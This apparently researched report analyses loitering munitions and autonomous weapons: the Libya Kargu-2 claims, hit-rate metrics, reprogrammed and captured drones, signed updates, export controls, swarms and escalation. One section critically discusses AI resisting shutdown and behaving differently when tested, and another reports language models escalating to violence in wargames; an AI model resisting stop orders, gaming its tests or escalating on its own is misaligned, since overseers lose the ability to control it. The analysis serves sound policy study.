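Patriot's software also treated a missing transponder reply as a sign of hostility. This is risky for aircraft because a friendly one with a broken transponder looks the same as an enemy. The same rule would be far riskier on the ground, where civilian vehicles such as buses don't carry military transponders.

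The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. For munitions, the software, display and training changes matter at least as much as requiring a person to approve the attack. A person did decide to fire at the Tornado, but their training had discouraged doubt and they had almost no information that might have raised it, so asking them to confirm again would hardly have helped.

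### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition attacked people by itself is supported by much less evidence than investigators had for the Tornado shooting, where they had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witnesses from two countries.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's final report, sent with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), describes fighting in March 2020 between forces affiliated with Libya's Government of National Accord and those of General Khalifa Haftar. One paragraph in the report of more than 500 pages, quoted by Bode and Watts, states that Haftar's retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", as well as other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish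 quadcopter with a range of 10 kilometres. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many newspapers reported this as the first time a weapon had hunted people on its own.

The experts' wording joins two kinds of weapon with "or", which leaves open which kind carried out any particular attack. They described how the weapons were programmed but did not state whether the Kargu-2 was in its autonomous or its manual mode. Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but the experts did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2. According to a commentary in the Red Cross's online case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it is also unclear whether the attacks took place without a connection to an operator.

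A munition that attacks without a connection does not necessarily choose its own target. In a 2018 promotional video, the Kargu-2's maker, STM, advertised "fire-and-forget" attacks on coordinates that an operator had entered. A munition can carry out such an attack with its radio off, but a person has still chosen the place. The experts' word "find" suggests that the weapon searched for its own targets, but their paragraph contains no evidence from a particular strike.

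STM denied the story, and its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". The denial isn't strong evidence either. Before the UN report, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning algorithms. Afterwards it described the weapon as autonomous only in navigation. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its description of the weapon, not the technology, which is plausible given the timing.

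To show that a machine selected and killed a person, investigators would have to establish that a Kargu-2 made the attack, that it was in autonomous mode, that no operator had picked the target and that somebody died as a result. The paragraph establishes none of these. Given STM's earlier advertising, such an attack may have happened, but the public evidence does not show that it did.

### Twenty-four munitions on paper

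Bode and Watts's 2023 study covers Libya among other wars and catalogues 24 loitering munitions. At least 16 states have acquired one or more of them. Bode and Watts deliberately included weapons that had seen combat, and added some that never entered service to show what designers had tried. For each weapon, they recorded the range, flight time, sensors, warhead and intended targets, along with any public information about its automation and the operator's role. They drew first on information from manufacturers and defence ministries, then on the press, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped them with Chinese and Russian material.

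All 24 weapons appear to have some automated navigation, and at least eight appear to have target-recognition software. Most makers advertise that a person approves the target, and most of the weapons reportedly have an abort command. Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control is still a widely accepted principle, but that some of these weapons seem to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without it.

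The earliest loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, looked for radar signals, which few civilian objects give off. Of the 24 weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue, 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. In a later summary of the study, they count 18 that makers advertise for use in populated areas. Populated areas contain many people and vehicles that resemble targets, so target-recognition software makes more mistakes there for each real target it finds.

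Munitions meant for use against people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, over distances of 5 to 50 kilometres. With a 5-kilometre range, a munition can reach any point in an area of about 79 square kilometres. With a 50-kilometre range, the area is about 7,900 square kilometres, and no test programme is likely to cover everything inside it. An operator does not have to use the whole area, but the weapon's range will not prevent it from being re-tasked into untested surroundings.

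The catalogue has small inconsistencies. In one table, the stated totals are eight munitions designed mainly against armour and 13 against people, but the table lists nine and 12. A larger weakness, which Bode and Watts acknowledge, is that the study relies on public material, much of it from makers. Makers may exaggerate autonomy to impress buyers and play it down before the United Nations, so the count of eight munitions with recognition software could be too high or too low. The study is better evidence of what makers are designing, and for which surroundings, than of how the weapons perform in combat.

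### What a hit rate leaves out

Ryan Tseng, the president of Shield AI, claims in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026) that munitions assisted by the company's Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. An entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, *Shield AI's Hivemind AI Enables Autonomous Strike Drones Used in Conflict Zones* (2026), names Ukraine as one of those conflicts and mentions greatly increased effectiveness. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated" and describes no particular strike, so it does little to confirm the company's figure.

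A company's reported hit rate depends first on which munitions it counts. If a unit launches 100, loses 40 to jamming and air defences, and hits something with 45 of the remaining 60, the rate is 75% of those that arrived and 45% of those launched. Both figures are correct, so a buyer would want to know which one the company is quoting.

The hit rate also doesn't show whether the target was lawful, or even whether it was the one people intended. Suppose the recogniser from the earlier example picks the targets for 100 munitions in each place, and 75 of them hit what it picked. The maker could report a hit rate of 75% in both places, but the munitions would hit about 69 military vehicles and 6 civilian ones near the front, and about 37 military vehicles and 38 civilian ones around the town.

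Two strikes show the difficulty of judging these weapons by whether they hit their targets. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still struck the tank its operator had chosen, which counts as a hit. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its software had probably aimed at the propane tanks, and if the drone struck them, that would also count as a hit.

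A high hit rate can protect people, because a munition that misses may land on a house. But hit rate measures guidance, and outside design conditions the main danger is that the munition chooses the wrong target. To measure that, a maker would have to publish what the operator meant each munition to hit and what it actually hit, and someone outside the company would have to check the record of actual hits.

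### Would a weapon resist being stopped?

Colijn and Podar claim that an autonomous weapon may resist an order to shut down. In their scenario, commanders try to recall a unit after a crisis has eased, but the system treats the recall as conflicting with its objective to "defend at all costs" and continues operating.

The claim that an autonomous weapon might avoid a stop order rests on *Corrigibility* (2015), a theoretical paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. If a system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, and can predict that a stop order would keep it from reaching that goal, then avoiding the order serves the goal. This requires software that plans ahead, represents the stop order as an obstacle and has some way of getting around it, but it doesn't require fear or a wish to survive.

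Scout AI's Fury uses an AI model to plan its mission, unlike a Harpy homing on a radar or a weapon whose model only labels images. If such a planning model also controlled the response to a stop order, it could misinterpret the order or give it too little weight against the original mission. Designers can reduce this risk by sending the order directly to the flight controls and warhead, bypassing the planning model.

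Colijn and Podar offer no case involving fielded munitions. Their scenario is invented, although their summary table states without qualification that AI "resists shutdown". A widely shared 2023 story about an American drone that attacked its operator in a simulation is no better evidence. Bode and Watts report that its Air Force source later called it a "thought experiment" and that the story was retracted.

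Colijn and Podar also warn that a system may behave well in tests but differently in the field because it has learned to satisfy its testers. That is a serious possibility for some kinds of AI, but a recogniser trained only on summer pictures will show the same pattern in winter without any deception.

Munitions can already fail to stop for ordinary reasons, such as a jammed link, a link-loss rule or a software fault like the one in Golden Horde's first test. To someone on the ground, any of these would look like a weapon that refuses to obey. The munition is destroyed when it strikes, so investigators could tell the difference only if it had transmitted a record of the orders it received and what its software did with them.

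## Civilian parts, captured weapons and hostile reprogramming

A munition may also stop responding to its operator because somebody else has taken control of it. Anyone who can replace a drone's software can change who controls it or what it does. The hardware rarely prevents this because many of the parts come from civilian products.

A small farm drone can use a recognition model to detect diseased plants and mark them on a map. With a different model, the same drone can detect vehicles and send their positions to an artillery unit. Software can also use the camera picture to steer the drone into a vehicle. An attack of this kind also requires a warhead, but the airframe, camera and processor can be identical in all three uses, so a customs officer who inspects them can't tell how the drone will be used.

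### Commercial drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces converted commercial drones to drop grenades, and the Lieber Institute's 2023 post cites reports that they knocked out Russian tanks this way. When such a drone becomes a weapon depends on the definition used. Biller and Schmitt, whom the post quotes, count only equipment designed for attacks, so an ordinary truck carrying a rocket launcher would not be a weapon system. The US Army's definition includes every component that a weapon needs to do its damage, so it arguably covers a converted drone, which would then be subject to legal review. The Army's definition suits drones better, because the designer's purpose matters little when an owner can change what the drone does by loading a file.

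A Russian volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, modifies commercial drones using only software. In 2023 it released "1001", a modified version of the control software for the Mavic 3, a quadcopter made by the Chinese company DJI and used by both the Russian and Ukrainian armies. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that 1001 removes DJI's limits on height, distance and no-fly zones, lets the drone fly without GPS and turns off the signal that identifies the drone to detectors. These changes make a camera drone much more useful to an army, though they don't add a warhead or pick targets.

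The group says it had installed the software on 100,000 drones by August 2024 and on 250,000 by the end of May 2025, at more than 400 service centres. Sam Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, doubts that anyone can verify this. Shakirov finds the figures plausible because they come to only one or two drones per centre per day.

DJI opposes military use of its drones and has stopped selling them to Russia and Ukraine, but buyers still get them through third parties, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

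### Captured drones

The Vampire is a six-rotor Ukrainian bomber drone that can carry 15 kilograms over tens of kilometres. Since 2024, Russian workshops have repaired captured ones because Russian industry can't supply enough heavy drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Become Dependent on Repairing Captured Ukrainian VAMPIRE Bomber Drones* (2026). The workshops replace broken parts and work on the software and control channels. A Canadian analyst found a catalogue of 3D-printed spares for these repairs. Levytska (2026), in *Russians are repairing captured Ukrainian Vampire drones*, adds that Russian soldiers claim to use more than 20 captured heavy drones near Kherson. Such drones also carry supplies to the front in the Sumy region, according to Russian state media.

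In August 2026 the Russian state outlet RT claimed in *Боец Ворон* (2026) that soldiers had restored more than 170 Vampires in a year and a half, or about nine a month, and were using them against Ukraine.

The numbers are larger for small attack drones. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Russian agency TASS, describes a laboratory in occupied Donetsk that takes apart about 1,500 captured drones in 15 days and builds 300 to 400 working ones. One team installs new firmware so that the drones operate on Russian frequencies. RBC-Ukraine says this output meets about a quarter of Russia's needs, but by its own figure of more than 1,000 launches a week, the share is less than a fifth. Both sides may exaggerate, since Russia wants to look resourceful and Ukraine wants Russian industry to look weak. But they agree that Russian workshops reuse Ukrainian drones, so the practice is well documented.

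These drones need a pilot. If an army captured an autonomous munition, it would get a recognition model probably trained to find that army's own vehicles. It could study the model to find out what the munition targets, or replace it with one trained to find the other side's vehicles. People might also blame the former owner for an attack with a captured weapon. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal speculated in August 2026 that Russia could use captured long-range drones in this way in Europe.

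### A break-in at the update servers

In July 2025 someone broke into the servers that distributed the 1001 software, put a false message on the laptops at the service centres and shut the servers down. The developers reported the break-in themselves. They checked the software and found no changes from the week before the attack, but told the centres to stop using the laptops. The case is therefore evidence that the update channel was compromised, but not that any drones were reprogrammed. If the intruder had replaced the software without anyone noticing, the service centres would have installed the replacement.

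The group installed the software only from its own laptops, hoping to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians, though there are occasional reports that a version leaked anyway. This centralised distribution also gave an intruder a single place to attack. Shakirov estimates that the shutdown could prevent up to 560 conversions a day, or nearly 8,000 in two weeks, although soldiers could turn to other conversion software.

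Other accounts are contested. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in February 2024 that it had breached Russian drone-control software and that Russian forces had lost access to their drones, according to the Kyiv Post. In Shakirov's more modest account of what seems to be the same operation, the attackers apparently flooded a volunteer project's servers with traffic, so that users couldn't update their controllers, and a second Ukrainian group also took credit. In July 2025 hackers said they had crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group and that thousands of drones would not reach the front. The company told a Russian news channel that it was working normally, and The Record could not verify the hackers' claims. Even if all these claims were true, none would involve an army taking over an enemy munition and giving it a new target.

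### When the supplier keeps the switch

A supplier can disrupt a drone without hacking it, by cutting off a service the drone needs. Many of Ukraine's mid-range attack drones depend on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, through which pilots can steer them at moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

On 14 October 2026, these drones began to lose their connection at speeds above 160 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. According to Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026), the restrictions ended on 24 October, but President Zelensky announced on 12 November that they were back along the whole front and in the occupied territories.

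A drone covers 100 kilometres in about 38 minutes at 160 km/h and about 86 minutes at 70 km/h. The slower flight gives Russian gunners more time to shoot it down, and the report that prompted the launch is older by the time the drone arrives. One Ukrainian commander said his unit lost drones worth more than $1 million in the first night.

On the first day, the open-source project Oko Gora recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment than the previous month's average. This single-day figure may overstate the fall if the project relies on drone video, because a drone that loses its link can't transmit its last pictures.

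Accounts differ on who ordered the restrictions. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two American officials and a Western one for the claim in its title. According to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, a US official denied that the president had made such a request, and Trump said that the United States had imposed no limits. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the US government owns and controls the Starshield systems and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides on any limits.

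Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but if the speed limit was meant to protect the refineries, it affected the wrong weapons. Cybernews notes that Ukraine doesn't use Starlink for those long-range attacks, and Ukraine says the limit disrupted Kyiv's defence against Russian drones.

Ukraine had benefited from the same power earlier in the year. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through third countries and mounted them on drones, one of which reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) describes how Ukraine and SpaceX first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h and then disconnected every terminal not on a list of verified users. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supplies.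 Russia's defence ministry said the block had made no difference, but blue News (2026) reports that Russian military bloggers complained of massive outages.

Nobody needed to change the drones' own software in either case. Each drone's link-loss rule determined what it did when it lost the connection, and the supplier may not have known that rule. A supplier trying to prevent one attack could therefore cause a different one if the rule is to continue or to search for a target.

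Armies also have a reason to do without a communications link if a supplier can cut it. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic alternative is a mix of communications channels and more autonomous drones. Such drones would be harder for both the supplier and their own operators to stop.

### What a signature proves

A manufacturer can sign an update with a secret key. The munition stores the matching public key and uses it to check that the update came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. With authentication, the munition accepts an order only if the sender proves it has the right key, and a good system also rejects a recording of an old order. Tamper resistance makes it harder for someone with physical access to the munition to read its keys or install other software.

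| What goes wrong | Do these measures help? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters an update before it reaches the munition | Yes, the signature no longer matches |
| An enemy without a key sends a false order | Yes, authentication rejects it |
| A captor installs new software | Tamper resistance may delay this, but the captor can replace the whole computer |
| Someone steals an operator's or manufacturer's key | No, not until the owner cancels the key and the munition learns of it |
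| An authorised person orders an unlawful attack | No, the order is genuine |
| The manufacturer signs a faulty update | No, the munition installs it normally |

A valid signature does not guarantee that software works. In Golden Horde's first test, a faulty software load made the bombs miss. If the Air Force's own engineers had signed that load, the signature would have been valid. Testing updates and releasing them gradually protects against such faults. An army can guard against a single dishonest or careless person by requiring two people to approve each update, though this adds some delay.

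Stolen keys are a particular problem for munitions that have to work without a communications link. The owner can cancel a stolen key in minutes, but a munition that is out of contact won't receive the cancellation and will still accept the thief's orders if they reach it. Keys that expire after each mission limit the damage.

There is little evidence on tamper resistance in the war. Euromaidan Press, relaying a *Forbes* analysis by the defence writer Vikram Mittal, reports that some Ukrainian drones carry malware that can block new software or reveal the position of whoever reuses the drone. The evidence for this is a video on social media. The Russian repair trade suggests that many captured drones have no such protection, or that workshops can get around it by using only the parts they need.

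Signatures also let whoever holds the signing key control which software a munition runs. If a munition runs only software signed by its foreign manufacturer, an enemy can't easily install a false update, but the army that bought it can't fix a dangerous fault by itself either. Buyers could ask for their own signing key, though that creates another key that someone could steal.

### DJI withdraws its own safeguard

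In 2013 DJI introduced software that kept its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. From 13 January 2025 it replaced these enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. A pilot near an airport now gets an alert and needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the software no longer stops the drone from flying there. Pilots received the change by tapping "Update" in their app.

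DJI (2025) argued that the old system was a voluntary measure from a time with few drone rules, and that the pilot should bear the final responsibility. It added that regulators now publish their own maps and that Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight, makes enforcement easier. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that some people suspected retaliation against the United States and that DJI denied it. The company had made the same change in several European countries in 2024, which supports the denial.

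DJI's reasoning is sound for pilots who want to obey the law. Determined attackers could already remove the no-fly zones, as the 1001 software did on a large scale, so the change probably matters most for careless pilots, whom the old software would have stopped. The 1001 software also turns off the identification signal, so authorities can't rely on that signal to find the most dangerous drones.

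The maker of a safeguard that exists only in software can remove it at any time. A government that relies on one, such as a no-fly zone or a limit on a munition's search area, should require it by law or contract and check after each update that it still works.

### Export controls and software

Governments usually control exports by listing goods, which works better for hardware than for software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, covers software specially designed or modified for listed weapons. This would normally include a program that divides targets among munitions. But the lists generally leave out freely available software, such as many general image recognition models. If someone in another country downloads such a model and retrains it on pictures of tanks, the dangerous version is created after the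 original has crossed the border.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states, classifies drones mainly by range and payload. Its strictest category covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and a less strict category covers those that can fly as far with lighter payloads. A Switchblade 600 flies 80 kilometres, which is below the range threshold for both categories, even if a hundred of them can divide targets among themselves. The regime also covers some software, but mainly software for drones and missiles with these ranges. Better target recognition does not move a short-range munition into a stricter category.

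Changes to American export rules have mostly concerned large drones. In 2020 the United States began to treat many drones slower than 800 km/h under the less strict category, even if they could carry a heavy payload. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large drones more like exports of crewed aircraft than of missiles. Both changes make sales easier, whether or not a drone's software chooses targets.

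ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to a list of equipment that companies may not start selling in the United States. The rule restricts imports, mainly because of concern about espionage, and does not stop anyone from exporting a drone or its software for use in a war.

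Restricting access to a service can work even when restricting sales of the hardware has not. Sales restrictions did not keep Starlink terminals away from Russian forces, but limiting service to a list of verified users in February 2026 disconnected terminals that were already at the front. Governments could do the same with munitions by giving updates or keys only to approved users. However, a munition can keep working with the software it already has.

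### Ten drones over a Russian base

In January 2018 Syrian rebels launched ten crude drones together at a Russian military base. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drones and weapons of mass destruction, calls this the closest example so far of harm from a swarm. His account does not indicate that the drones coordinated in flight, so it is evidence of a salvo by a non-state group, not of a swarm. Russia said it had defeated the drones, while a group called the Free Alawite Movement claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher worth $400 million, and Kallenborn points out that both had reasons to lie.

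He cites the technology company Intel to show how easily drone numbers can grow. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, but these were light shows, in which the drones only follow a choreography.

Russian Hackers for the Front is better evidence of what volunteers can do with software. Even if its figures are several times too high, this non-state group has modified tens of thousands of drones. But it works in support of an army and has hundreds of service centres that police are not trying to close. A terrorist group would still have to obtain many drones and warheads and launch them in secret. The software could become the easiest part of an attack to obtain, since any number of groups can use one leaked copy.

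### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn would count only armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, because people can add drones until a swarm passes any threshold for mass casualties and because the drones can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The label would bring such swarms under the treaties that keep weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of space. In a longer study, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, he adds that swarms could kill many people but would probably be a poor strategic deterrent.

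Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reaches the same conclusion for swarms of thousands, which she thinks no operator could meaningfully control. She relies on a 1977 United Nations definition of weapons of mass destruction that includes future weapons comparable in destructive effect to atomic, radioactive, chemical or biological ones. She hopes the stigma of that label would deter states from using such swarms.

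The number of people a swarm could kill is not enough to make it a weapon of mass destruction, because enough artillery shells can also kill any number of people and nobody calls a shell one. Kallenborn's case is stronger if it rests on how few people an attack requires, since firing thousands of shells takes many gun crews. So far, though, even the commanders in the OFFSET exercise depended on a crew of other people.

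The casualty thresholds differ too. If Intel's 2,018 drones had each killed one person, they would have passed the thresholds of one or two thousand casualties that Kallenborn mentions, but the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people. Supporters can reply that the 1977 definition also includes chemical weapons, which have often killed far fewer.

Whether swarms are indiscriminate depends on where they fight and what they look for. Kallenborn concedes that ships on the open sea are easier to identify than soldiers on land. Viveros Álvarez warns that one drone could mistake a school bus for a target and pass the mistake on, leading the others to attack more buses. That danger is real, but it comes from shared data and models, and it can occur even in a swarm of five. She goes too far when she argues that using a weapon of mass destruction would by itself satisfy the contextual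 elements of crimes against humanity. Those crimes require an attack directed against civilians, and sending a swarm against warships would not meet that requirement.

A ban on swarms that attack people, or a limit on how many munitions one person may release, would address these dangers more directly than the label "weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn's category would also be hard to verify because, as he acknowledges, full autonomy exists mainly in code. Inspectors could count two thousand armed drones in a warehouse, but a software update the night before an attack could determine whether the drones fit the category.

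## How these weapons could widen or speed up a conflict

A faulty update, an outdated order or a stolen key can send a munition to the wrong target. The harm may end there, or the other side may respond by attacking harder, in more places or against new kinds of target, which would escalate the conflict even if nobody intended it to.

Re-taskable and autonomous munitions could widen or speed up a conflict in four main ways. Opposing weapons could react to each other before leaders can intervene. A government could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. It could also assume the worst when it can't tell what a munition will hit. Finally, cheap swarms could tempt governments to strike first. All four are plausible, but the best experiments on uncrewed aircraft suggest restraint rather than escalation.

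### When weapons react to each other

Suppose two hostile states keep munitions in the air on either side of a border. State A's munitions attack any radar that tracks them, and state B's attack any vehicle that launches a munition. One of B's radars tracks one of A's munitions, which attacks it. A's software launches a replacement, B's munitions attack the launch vehicle, and A's other vehicles launch more. If each reaction takes two minutes and a defence minister needs 20 minutes to get a reliable account, ten reactions will have taken place before the minister can decide how to respond.

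Every weapon in this example follows rules that a person approved. The chain continues only if both sides let software respond without further human approval, each response triggers another, and neither side runs out of munitions.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that such a war could be harder to end. A ceasefire order reaches only munitions that still have a communications link, and a munition that attacks ten minutes after a ceasefire could restart the fighting.

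An army can't discover such a chain by testing its own weapons, because it can't rehearse against an enemy's real software. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) reports that at least eleven states had announced research on military swarms by 2021, which makes at least 55 possible pairs of opponents. It also argues that swarms modelled on insects and birds inherit the unpredictability of natural swarms along with their ability to adapt. The argument is based on documents about how armies and engineers imagine swarms, so it doesn't show how unpredictable any particular swarm is.

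Munitions are slow compared with software, which weakens the argument that they could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, lists missile defence and electronic warfare among the systems that must decide at machine speed, and loitering munitions and swarms among those slow enough for people to take part in the decision. A munition flying at 100 km/h needs 24 minutes to cover 40 kilometres, and an operator with a working link can stop it on the way. Mission parameters also limit escalation. Munitions permitted to attack only radars in one valley can destroy every radar there, but they can't launch a missile attack on a capital.

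The fighting can spread beyond the valley only if people, or software that gives the munitions their orders, widen the mission. Some evidence suggests that such software could be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The models are old by now, and nobody has explained the behaviour well. On its cause, League and Dawson (2026) write "We Don't Know" in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* These experiments are weak evidence about a munition's recognition model, but they are a good reason not to let a planning system like Scout AI's Fury widen an operation by itself.

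### The flash crash of 2010

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, calls a runaway exchange between autonomous weapons a "flash war". In his book *Army of None* (2018), he compares it to the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, one firm's automated program sold a huge number of futures contracts, high-speed trading programs passed them back and forth, and American shares lost about a trillion dollars within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. The idea of a flash war has spread widely, and *Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it among the new risks expected from military AI.

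Scharre is right about the mechanism. The trading programs belonged to different owners, reacted to each other's trades, and had never been tested together. Opposing armies' weapons would also react to each other without having been tested together.

The comparison with automated trading suits cyber operations, electronic warfare and missile defence much better than loitering munitions. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, and each sale changes the price that other programs react to. A loitering munition has to fly to its target and can strike only once, so an exchange between munitions would take minutes or hours and use up weapons on both sides.

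The market was also far easier to stabilize than a war would be. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which futures prices began to recover, and the stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Scharre himself points out that a war has no referee to call a time-out. Deaths also cannot be reversed, and they give leaders new reasons to keep fighting. The flash crash comparison therefore makes a war between munitions seem faster and easier to undo than it would be.

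### A mistake that looks like a decision

Suppose a munition meant for a fuel depot hits an army headquarters. The attacker calls it an accident, but the victims can't tell whether that is true, because the attacker would probably say the same after a deliberate strike. The victims' leaders retaliate to avoid looking weak. The attacker's leaders know the strike was an accident, so they may see the retaliation as the real start of a wider war.

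Better engineering prevents most accidental strikes, but it makes the remaining ones look more deliberate. Suppose a munition hits a headquarters, and the victims' leaders had put the chance of a deliberate attack on it that week at 5% and the chance of an accidental hit at 1%. After the strike, they should consider a deliberate attack five times as likely as an accident, a probability of about 83%. If engineers had made accidents ten times rarer, that probability would be about 98%.

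A state hit by one of these munitions may retaliate against the wrong state if it misjudges whose munition it was, which is an easy mistake when armies reuse captured weapons. This leads to escalation only if its leaders choose to retaliate rather than accept the accused state's excuse, and they often have good reasons to accept it.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission. Lin-Greenberg (2022) writes in *Wargame of Drones* that this nearly triggered American strikes on air-defence sites in Cuba. President Kennedy held back, though he said the United States should destroy the sites if they fired on more aircraft. The incident brought two nuclear powers close to war, but their leaders had time to think and avoided it.

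A government can check an ally's claim that a strike was an accident much more easily than an enemy's. After a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, investigators had evidence from both countries. Each of two enemies would have only its own evidence and little reason to believe the other's.

### Not knowing where a munition will go

Some radars, satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "entanglement" in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), and argues that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten such systems. An army might attack one simply to win a conventional battle, but the attack would also damage the enemy's ability to command nuclear weapons, as Acton explains in *For Better or for Worse* (2019).

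He describes three kinds of pressure that could then lead to nuclear war. Under "misinterpreted warning", a government that loses an early-warning radar believes a nuclear attack is about to follow. Under the "damage-limitation window", it fears it will soon be unable to destroy or intercept enough enemy missiles to protect itself, and feels it has to act while it still can. The third, crisis instability, is the older fear of losing one's own nuclear forces before using them.

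Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, adds that governments may mistake conventional weapons for nuclear ones before launch. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he gives the example of China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either kind of warhead. If China deployed conventional DF-26s and American intelligence mistook them for nuclear ones, the United States would wrongly believe that China had made a major escalation.

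Acton's examples do not include re-taskable munitions, but by the same reasoning, they create a similar uncertainty about their targets. If a munition can circle, turn and accept new coordinates, its course reveals little about what it will attack.

In an invented example, state A sends ten munitions toward state B. The munitions can reach four ammunition depots, an early-warning radar and a command post that handles both nuclear and conventional orders. Each site takes two munitions to destroy. B's leaders score the harm from losing a depot as 1 and the harm from losing both the radar and the command post as 100. They think there is a 5% chance that A will attack those two sites if it can.

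| | The munitions can attack only depots | The munitions can attack any of the six sites |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for B | 4 | 103 |
| Average loss that B expects | 4 | about 9 |

In the worst case, four munitions destroy the radar and the command post, and the other six destroy three depots. Re-tasking roughly doubles B's expected loss (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 103), but it makes the worst case about 26 times as bad. If B's leaders prepare for the worst, they will respond as though their nuclear command were under attack, even if A never considered attacking it.

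The example assumes that B knows the munitions can be re-tasked, that B cannot learn their orders, and that B has nuclear-related sites within their range. Many wars won't meet the last condition, since small munitions fly tens of kilometres and governments usually keep nuclear forces further back.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes the danger, noting that countries have struck systems able to carry nuclear or conventional weapons without causing a nuclear war. It also argues that entanglement may deter attacks, because leaders who can't be sure what they would hit may hold back. Both points have some force, but there have been few such strikes, and a strike on a country without nuclear weapons would prove little about the risk of nuclear war.

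This kind of deterrence depends on a person weighing the consequences of a strike. A planner may remove an early-warning radar from the target list because of what it is connected to, but a munition that homes on any radar matching its target profile can't make that judgement. A person therefore has to make it when setting the search area, and again whenever an operator moves that area.

### Striking first with something cheap

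A battery with 12 interceptors can stop at most 12 munitions before it has to reload, assuming that each interceptor can destroy only one. If an attacker sends 40 before then, at least 28 get through. Few armies could afford to do this to every battery at once with expensive missiles, but cheap munitions might make it affordable.

Suppose each side in a crisis has 100 munitions in storage containers, and 40 can destroy 80 of the other side's on the ground. The side that attacks first would have 60 left against 20. Even if neither government wants a war, each has a reason to attack first because it knows that waiting could leave it with only 20 munitions.

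Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that a group of experts convened by the research institute RAND concluded that AI which combines data from many sensors could lead governments to believe their nuclear weapons are vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. The group was concerned with finding missiles, but a swarm that searches an area for missile launchers could in principle find and destroy them in the same flight.

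An attack on nuclear forces has to succeed almost completely, however, because a single surviving launcher can destroy a city. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 50 mobile launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5%. Even if the chance is 99% for each launcher, there is a 39% chance that at least one survives. Small warheads also do little damage to hardened silos, and loitering munitions can't reach submerged submarines.

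Destroying only half of a country's air defences is still useful, so an attacker is much more likely to be tempted to strike early against them than against nuclear forces. But a government that sees its air defences collapse may not trust the attacker to stop there. It might move its missiles out of their bases or give commanders permission to fire sooner, and the attacker could mistake either step for preparations to launch.

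### RAND's wargame

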